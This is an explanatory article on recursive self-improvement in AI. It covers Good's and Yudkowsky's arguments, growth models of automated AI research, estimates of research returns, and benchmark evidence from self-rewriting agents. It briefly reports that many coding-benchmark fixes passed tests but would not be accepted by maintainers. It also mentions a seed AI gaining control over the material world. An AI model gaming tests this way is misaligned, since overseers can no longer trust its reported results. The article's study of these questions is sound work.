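# Recursive self-improvement of AI and its effects on who leads AI research

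## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to further development. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the idea in 1965, and for decades it interested mainly futurists, philosophers and a few computer scientists. By 2026 leading AI companies were describing it as a possible next stage of their own work. Much of the disagreement about whether the process has begun arises because writers use the phrase for very different things, from a chatbot that helps an engineer fix a bug to a laboratory with no human researchers.

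### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its day. Today's frontier models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Building one takes computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms and skilled staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes overlapping stages of development that need these inputs in different proportions. Workers first collect and clean the training data, which can take a lot of labour. In pre-training, which needs large amounts of compute and data, the developer runs the network over an immense number of examples while an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the material better. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions and solve problems, before testing and releasing it.

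The final training run comes after a long period of trial and error. Researchers test new ideas on small models first, because many fail and a full-scale run is too expensive to risk on an untested recipe. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, Claude's developer, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing what to try next). Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, come years apart. Between them, according to Anthropic, progress comes mostly from making something bigger, finding out what fails and fixing it. An AI system can help with any of these steps.

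*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), roughly estimates how fast the inputs to AI training grow. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, and spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, improves about threefold, though some estimates run to sixfold. The product of these three factors is a little over eleven, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". Because a better algorithm has much the same effect as more chips, an AI system that can only write software can still increase the effective compute used to train its successors.

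### Good's argument and its missing step

Good developed the argument over several years. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, records Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and finds the self-improvement mechanism in a text Good wrote in 1959. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby. People would educate it, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine, after which science would develop explosively.

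*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by I. J. Good, contains the most widely quoted version of the argument. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

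An ultraintelligent machine could probably build a machine better than itself, as Good infers, because it would be much better at building machines than the people who built it. But Good also says that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he gives no argument in the passage for getting from one better machine to an explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that Good leaves implicit the repeated process in which the first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on.

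Even endless self-improvement would not necessarily produce an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 per cent to a system's original capability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on, halving each time. The system keeps improving forever but never gains more than 20 per cent in total. An explosion requires each round to add enough design ability to more than offset the greater difficulty of the next, and the rounds must not take too long. Whether AI research meets these conditions is an empirical question that no definition of ultraintelligence can settle.

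### Yudkowsky and the term

Ord credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it to define a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and improve itself, and then to improve itself recursively. In that work's default scenario, a single seed AI became superintelligent as fast as physics allowed and gained potential control over the material world.

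Yudkowsky narrowed the meaning of "recursive self-improvement" in December 2008, during a written debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he reserved the term for an AI that rewrites its own source code and did not apply it to humanity's invention of farming or science. People who invented science kept thinking with the same brains. An AI that finds a better algorithm for storing memories than the one it uses can install it, changing the system that does its thinking.

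Yudkowsky saw the gap in Good's argument, which is that a program able to improve itself may soon stop improving. An optimising compiler, a program that translates source code into fast machine code, can process its own source, gain perhaps 50 per cent in speed, and then improve no further. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes, which led to a few more before the improvements stopped. Yudkowsky compared the threshold for sustained self-improvement to that of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more and grows if it leads to 1.0006. Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recast Good's thesis as a problem about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by applying its intelligence to its own design.

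Yudkowsky nevertheless concluded in the 2008 essay that a self-improving AI should either stall or shoot upward, with only a very narrow path in between. In 2026, AI systems do part of the work of AI research and people do the rest, and this mixed research has so far neither stalled nor shot upward. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who expected a period in which human programmers push the system along, but it means we can learn little from his prediction about the stage AI research has reached.

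The same debate produced a more useful tool, a test of how strong a loop is. One could already call Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, recursive, because chip engineers use computers. But Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work on ten-year-old machines, a doubling would take nineteen months instead of eighteen, so the loop is weak. If the engineers were software running on the chips they designed, each doubling of speed would halve the calendar time to the next. Hanson replied that if "recursive" means a loop of factors that each encourage the next, such a loop may or may not accelerate, and if it means accelerating growth, one still has to show that a given scenario is recursive.

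### Three meanings in current use

Later writers have not resolved the ambiguity Hanson complained of. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that do anything from a small part of the research to all of it, and includes loops whose gains soon run out. By this definition, recursive self-improvement has been going on for a decade, since Ord's earliest example of AI helping to build AI is a 2016 project that used it to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks.

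Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean full automation, in which an AI system is "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company wrote in 2026 that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, calls a similar case "autonomous" recursive self-improvement. Its definition allows some human direction and dependence on human infrastructure, as long as anyone using the term specifies how much human involvement remains and where.

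Self-sustaining acceleration is different again. It means progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. The nearest idea in the older academic literature comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) defined and surveyed self-improving programs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes his three levels. Self-modification changes code without necessarily improving it, as some computer viruses do. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement improves the ability to improve, which could in principle go on without limit. According to the 2026 paper, no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong level as of July 2026.

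One of these can easily occur without another. A company could automate every research job, and progress could still slow once its AI systems had used up the easier improvements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of the process, also allows for a largely closed loop with substantial human participation, provided that the AI-generated contributions are evaluated and put into use efficiently.

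At the end of 2026, Ord could say that recursive self-improvement has begun and Anthropic could say that it has not, even if they agree on the facts, because they use the term in different senses. Self-sustaining acceleration has not been demonstrated. Evidence that recursive self-improvement has begun in the broad sense does not show that it has begun in the other senses. A rising share of AI-written code shows that AI systems take part in AI research, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that more participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

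*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, criticises the use of labels such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" for very different ambitions. It sorts the work by what the system improves (its behaviour in use, its training, the evaluator that scores it, or the research process itself) and by how far people remain involved. Bounded self-refinement, which converges towards a result that researchers can evaluate, is already industrial practice, but open-ended improvement is not. The survey finds constraints on open-ended improvement wherever researchers have been able to measure.

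### Three feedback loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought, distinguishes three loops through which AI systems can improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, data, fine-tuning methods and anything else that needs no new hardware. The central case is AI automating all research and engineering inside an AI company. In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over research and design at semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run additional factories, and even mine the raw materials. The extra chips are used to train better AI systems, which design better robots.

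Each loop has a delay before an improvement strengthens further research. Ord calls this the generation time and compares it to the delay in audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. When they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to come back, and the volume climbs in steps of that length. For AI, Forethought put the main delay in the software loop at about three months in 2025, the time it took to train a new state-of-the-art model. Putting new chip technology into existing factories and producing a new stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years.

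Software has the shortest delay because nothing physical has to change. A company can use a better training algorithm on all the chips it already owns, whereas a better chip design is useless until a factory has made the chips. Some software changes do not need a full training run. Fine-tuning can bring improvements within days, and so might a change to the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. The three-month delay could shrink further if AI systems find faster ways to train, or grow if developers choose longer runs.

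Forethought expects automation to come in the same order. An AI company has direct access to its own researchers' workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them. In the chip industry, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice, and experiments need physical equipment. Automating chip production would require advanced robots, and robotics has moved comparatively slowly. If the software loop alone compressed years of progress into months or less, on a roughly fixed stock of chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Although Forethought expects software to be automated first, it considers software the least certain of the three to accelerate, and chip production the most likely to do so eventually.

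### What the "self" refers to

Yudkowsky's seed AI was a single program working on itself, whereas present practice looks more like an organisation. When a company uses its current model to help build the next, AI agents write code and run tests, other software scores the results, people set the direction, and a computing cluster trains a new set of parameters. The current model can stay unchanged, and its successor may have a different design. The whole arrangement improves from round to round, so *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models an entire research and development system, made up of the AI models and the processes that generate, evaluate, train and deploy their successors.

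Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what would supply the signal that one version of a system is better than another. Code and mathematics can be checked automatically, and training against such checks accounts for much of the recent progress in both. Salvaggio doubts that this success extends to the other abilities a system would need to improve itself, such as recognising that an approach has failed and starting again. Agents that all run on the same trained model may also converge on the same ideas, which Salvaggio compares to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. The objection is strongest against a system closed to outside input. A laboratory with human experts, fresh data and real users gets corrections from outside, though it has to wait for them.

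If the "self" is a whole research operation, the step missing from Good's argument is whether each round of improvement adds research ability faster than the remaining problems get harder. If it does, the loop accelerates; otherwise, the gains shrink until progress again depends on how fast chips and staff grow. If the loop accelerates, who benefits depends on whether the improvements stay with the operation's owner. They might stay inside one company and widen its lead over a rival a few months behind, which Ord counts among the dangers. They might also reach competitors through published papers, departing employees and models trained on the leader's outputs, in which case the whole field would speed up together.

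## When the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

In 1995, Charles Jones published a model of economic growth in which research ability improves while problems get harder to solve. It can explain why economies grew at a fairly steady rate through the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because technology improves through research inside the model, but lasting growth depends on a rising supply of researchers that the model takes as given. Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from Jones's equation and replace the human researchers with AI systems.

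### Jones's equation

Let A stand for the level of a technology, which in AI research is usually algorithmic efficiency, and L for the amount of research labour. In Jones's model, A improves at the speed

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the improvement per unit of time, and δ (delta) sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Two hundred people working at the same time get in each other's way and sometimes make the same discovery, so they achieve less than twice as much as one hundred. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the higher A is, the more work it takes to raise it by 1 per cent.

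Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed staff, the growth rate falls as A rises. To keep the growth rate constant, the staff has to grow at β/λ times the rate at which the technology improves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as fields where steady progress has taken more and more researchers.

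### When AI systems supply the labour

Suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour then depends on how much compute the developer has for running them, C, and on how much work they do per unit of compute. If doubling A lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, then L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes δ C^λ A^(λ−β). Hold C fixed. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls and progress fades. If they are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate.

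Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the two outcomes with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress fades even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and all the later ones fit within eight months of the start. Progress speeds up when the number of papers needed rises less than twofold with each doubling, and slows when it rises more, because each doubling of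 efficiency also doubles the workforce.

From here on, r means the ratio λ/β, which measures the returns to research effort. It is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and a fully automated loop accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues and Forethought also use r this way, but Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both versions equal 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

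With those values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7 per cent less time. Because the doubling times shrink by a fixed percentage, their sum is finite, at about 15 times the first. If the first doubling took six months, A would reach infinity after about seven and a half years. If λ were 0.4, each doubling would take about 7 per cent longer than the one before.

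| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 times the first | 15 times the first |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | the same | 10 times the first | no limit |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 14 times the first | no limit |

Close to the threshold, an accelerating loop and a fading one look alike for a long time. The fading loop in the table takes less than twice as long as the accelerating one to reach a thousandfold gain in efficiency. The pace also depends on more than r. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last.

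The step L = C·A holds when an improvement reduces the compute needed to run AI systems, because the developer can then run proportionally more of them. An improvement that reduces the compute needed for training gives the developer a more capable system instead, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that the gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in numbers. They call this assumption potentially questionable, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Ord describes the result as a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, and treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more effective.

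### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation. When a technology improves at a steady rate, r equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it, whether people or machines do the work. Forethought used such estimates from the institute Epoch AI. For computer vision, where Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers, the central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for less relevant areas of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

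Chan and colleagues rely on later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research labour by the number of different authors publishing in a subfield. Their central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues infer from these figures that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. A tenfold growth rate requires about eight and a half doublings. If the first takes four and a half months, which is roughly the recent pace of software progress, nine doublings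 take about 17 months. The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears. But it starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from replacing thousands of human researchers with an AI workforce that Chan and colleagues estimate to be equivalent to millions.

The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. In Jones's model λ is at most 1, because extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. One likely explanation is that the author counts leave out other inputs that were growing at the same time, above all compute. If λ were instead 0.6 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years rather than 17 months, and efficiency would have to improve about a millionfold along the way.

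Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true r could be lower or higher than the estimates. All the data come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from having more chips. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains at high training compute and small ones at low compute. The true r could also be higher, because most estimates count only improvements in pre-training and leave out fine-tuning and better tools. Counting authors can bias the estimates either way, depending on how broadly the field is defined. Economists have also tested Jones's equation only on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, whereas growth in an intelligence explosion would be many times faster.

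### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Knowing that r is above 1 isn't enough to predict how long the acceleration would last. Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by simulating the period after full automation. They begin at the point where AI can replace each researcher in a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's compute stays fixed from then on. Research labour rises 900-fold, but they expect software progress to speed up at first by a factor of only 2 to 32, with a median of 8, because the AI systems would duplicate some work and have limited compute for experiments.

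Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, and it depends on several judgements. They start from Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They raise it again, to about 4, to account for improvements made after pre-training. Then they lower it to 3 because experimental compute would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software improves. If one of the multipliers is a sixth too high, the median falls to about 1. They therefore use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6.

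They also assume a limit on how efficient software can become. Human learning from birth to expertise takes about 10^24 computing operations by one estimate, and they suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take 10^28. After adding guesses about how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner, they conclude that software could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching the limit. In the simulation, r falls a little with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. At the median values, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, so progress stops accelerating while most of the possible improvement is still to come.

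Davidson and Houlden did many runs with different values and found about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would compress at least ten. These are years of total progress at recent rates. Because about half of that progress came from compute, three years of it corresponds to about six years of software progress.

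Much of the 60 per cent figure comes from the initial jump in research labour, so it is not the probability that the loop feeds on itself. If software progress becomes eight times faster on the first day and stays at that pace, a year brings eight years of software progress, or four years of total progress. Ten years of progress in one year is a better test of the feedback loop, since it usually needs both a distant ceiling and an r that stays high for a long time. Davidson and Houlden think this plausible but unlikely. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers, least of all the distance to the ceiling.

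### Growth without an asymptote

In the standard model, any constant r above 1 makes A grow to infinity by a definite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; modellers usually think the curve will fit for a while and then break down as some limit approaches. Ord also shows that progress can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity, although the asymptote has encouraged the opposite idea.

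The mistake comes from always writing the growth of A as a power of A. Take instead

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve. But A never becomes infinite in finite time, because the time needed to reach a given level, which is the integral of dA/(A log A) from the starting level, also grows without limit as that level rises. The solution is an exponential of an exponential. Research might follow this formula if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learned from one another's results. Ord admits that this is a narrow possibility, which a little extra duplication could easily rule out.

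Delays make it far more likely that growth stays finite. In Jones's equation, improvement is continuous, so every gain in efficiency strengthens the research workforce at once. In practice, each gain takes time to feed back into research. If this generation time stays at three months, there are four rounds of improvement a year, and the total gain is finite however large each finite improvement is.

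A can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then, so the generation time has to approach zero. Ord proves that there is an asymptote exactly when the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite and A grows without bound from round to round. Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. If AI researchers running on their own chips take two years to double computing speed, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

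How much each round contributes hardly matters to whether A reaches infinity in finite time. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n of a year, so that the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. These times add up to infinity, so there is no asymptote even if every round multiplies A by an astronomical and growing factor. If the nth round instead takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total is finite, and A reaches infinity even if the nth round adds just 1/n to it.

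Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very fast, such as an AI system rewriting the program that gives it its tools, but they affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research and would soon run out of improvements. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which developers spend some of each software gain on shorter training runs, and the results barely changed. That version lets training time halve whenever progress doubles in speed, with no minimum. If generation times do have a minimum, Ord expects exponential growth at human speed, then a rising growth rate as generation times fall, then exponential growth at a much higher rate until A approaches some ceiling and levels off.

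The process could still be fast and dangerous. If automation made AI research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress. But rising growth rates should be interpreted with care, because they can rise forever without leading to an asymptote. If AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, those figures would not show that it was heading for one, though many observers would conclude that it was. No finite run of measurements can settle the matter, since slow growth now can give way to faster growth later, or the reverse. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

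### How close AI research is to the threshold

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI is already improving research enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time, which Ord argues is very unlikely. Chan and colleagues define the term as years of advances taking months or less, which does not require capability to become infinite.

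Cunningham and colleagues' test, which does not require full automation, multiplies three responses in the feedback loop: how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, how much capability rises with efficiency, and how much research effort rises with capability. If the product is greater than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates.

They set the response of efficiency to research effort at 1, because efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and compute. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, tripling training compute has gone with a gain of about seven points, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They have almost no direct evidence on the remaining response, that of research effort to capability, so they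 calculate how large it would need to be. Seven extra points must bring roughly three times as much research effort, or about 15 per cent more per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, so the observed gain is roughly 9 per cent per point, compounded. The real figure is probably lower. Staff are likely to overestimate their uplift, and finishing tasks faster does not speed up research as a whole by the same factor, because labour is only one of its inputs.

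Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless expect the figure to rise, because an average over 16 points can hide a much stronger effect at the top of the range. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which were of almost no use to them. They also cite an OpenAI report from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company would be unlikely to shift so much compute to AI labour unless that labour had become much more valuable. They therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

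The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. It assumes a return to research effort of 1, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for AI are all higher. Replacing 1 with 1.2 lowers the threshold to about 13 per cent per point, and replacing it with 1.9 lowers it to about 8 per cent, slightly below the observed 9 per cent. The substitution is rough, because Cunningham and colleagues count compute as part of research effort and Ho and Whitfill counted only authors. Still, the gap between 9 and 15 per cent is within the uncertainty of the estimates.

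The calculation also leaves out economic feedback loops. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops add to the software loop and could push the combined feedback past the threshold when software alone falls short. They expect the economic loops to be slower and have not yet estimated how strong they are.

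### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

So far we have treated capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues split it into a narrow part, the abilities that help find better algorithms, and a broad part, the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow part feeds back into AI research. An AI system could therefore become very good at making training cheaper, and its successors even better, while progress on work that is harder to measure stayed slow.

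They think that acceleration in the near term is more likely to be narrow, mainly in work that a computer can check automatically. Other abilities may depend on data that efficient algorithms cannot supply. But a narrow system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every area.

The choice of measure can hide the difference. The evaluation organisation METR, for example, publishes a time horizon, which tracks the length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete. According to Ord, this horizon could in principle become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. The system would only have become perfectly reliable at that kind of task, and it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

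Even within AI research, acceleration may come in spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. If that process comes to need only a tenth of the compute it used before, the total falls to 55 per cent of what it was, and the company can do 1.8 times as much training with the same chips. Reducing the process to a thousandth of its original compute raises that gain to just under 2 times. The loop may be strong enough to accelerate at the start, but it stalls once the other process uses nearly all the compute. The same happens when there is little room for improvement. If a piece of code already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip.

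Some evidence already fits this pattern. Cunningham and three co-authors at METR let an AI agent search for ways to speed up the training of a small language model, and compared its spending with the cost of human work on the same problem. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress flattened out after a few thousand dollars, while people kept making gains at about 2,500 dollars for each 1 per cent. The result comes from a single run on one task, and a more capable agent may get further before it stalls. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to record which kinds of algorithm gain most from AI-assisted research. A temporary spurt and the start of a lasting acceleration can produce the same rise in overall efficiency, and only such a breakdown would show whether the slower components were speeding up too.

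## Which parts of AI research AI systems can do

AI progress could accelerate in some kinds of work and stall in others, depending on which research tasks AI systems can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. It uses Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building the code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI's use of agents grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. In tests, AI systems do best on work that a computer can score and worst when someone has to judge whether the work was worth doing.

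### Writing and repairing code

SWE-bench, a standard test of programming, gives a model an open-source program and a real bug report. The model has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the program's own tests. According to Anthropic, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. But Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study which found that project maintainers would not have accepted many of the passing changes.

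Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds in its employees' coding sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer has no clear specification, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude grades the sessions and counts one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. In one session, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. An engineer would normally have needed two to three days. The engineer had told Claude very little about the cause, but the goal of stopping the crashes was clear.

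Research code is harder to debug because a faulty experiment may run to the end and produce a misleading number. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on 41 bugs from the company's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 per cent, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. This was higher than its predecessor's score but below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement. Agents also need help with tasks they eventually complete. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

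### Running and optimising experiments

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same optimisation test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Data Science Dojo reports that Mythos 5, a later model, made the code nearly 70 times faster on what appears to be the same test.

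The possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these figures do not mean that Anthropic can train its frontier models 52 times faster. Anthropic says the comparison between models is more informative than the multiple. The human figure covers only a few hours of work, so it does not show how far a person could get in a week.

OpenAI has a similar test called NanoGPT, in which an agent with a single H100 chip tries to train a small language model to a target quality as fast as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that the agent eliminates. The best human solution scores 72.38 per cent, which makes training about 3.6 times faster. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra outperformed its predecessor, but cautions that the test does not show that a model can design and operate a training run at frontier scale.

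The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the whole post-training process of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided which changes to keep. After four rounds it scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. People had chosen the objective and the kinds of change it could try.

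Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has already made AI development more efficient. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the system builds on the better ones. The survey credits it with better scheduling in Google's data centres, simpler circuits for AI chips, and faster code for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. These improvements help Google build later AI systems, so the survey considers AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development.

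### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent can also search for improvements to its own code. The start-up Weco AI sells a research agent called AIDE. Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* describes how AIDE writes a program, runs and scores it, and then refines the most promising versions, so that the attempts branch like a tree. In July 2026 Weco introduced AIDE², which adds an outer loop that tries to improve the research agent's own code in the same way.

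Noqta's blog post *AIDE²* (2026) describes a system that uses an outer loop to improve an AI agent. The loop proposes a change to the agent's tools or instructions, tests the modified agent on benchmarks, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats. It changes only the code and instructions around the language model, not the model's parameters or the benchmarks. According to the post, the loop ran for eight days and produced an agent that beat one that human experts had tuned for two years.

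The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system, works in a similar way but keeps a branching archive of coding agents instead of only the current best version. The agents modify their own code, and the system uses their scores on SWE-bench and a second coding benchmark to decide which to keep. An unremarkable agent can therefore still be the ancestor of a better one. Parts of the search procedure stay fixed, so the system does not rewrite everything that determines how it improves.

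A better score after many rounds shows that the search worked. To show that self-improvement compounds, researchers would also have to have the improved agent run the next round and find that it makes progress faster than the original would have.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* would class both systems as bounded self-refinement. An open-ended system would also change its criteria for improvement or the way it improves, and would have no fixed external evaluator. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code is still bounded if every version is judged by the same benchmark.

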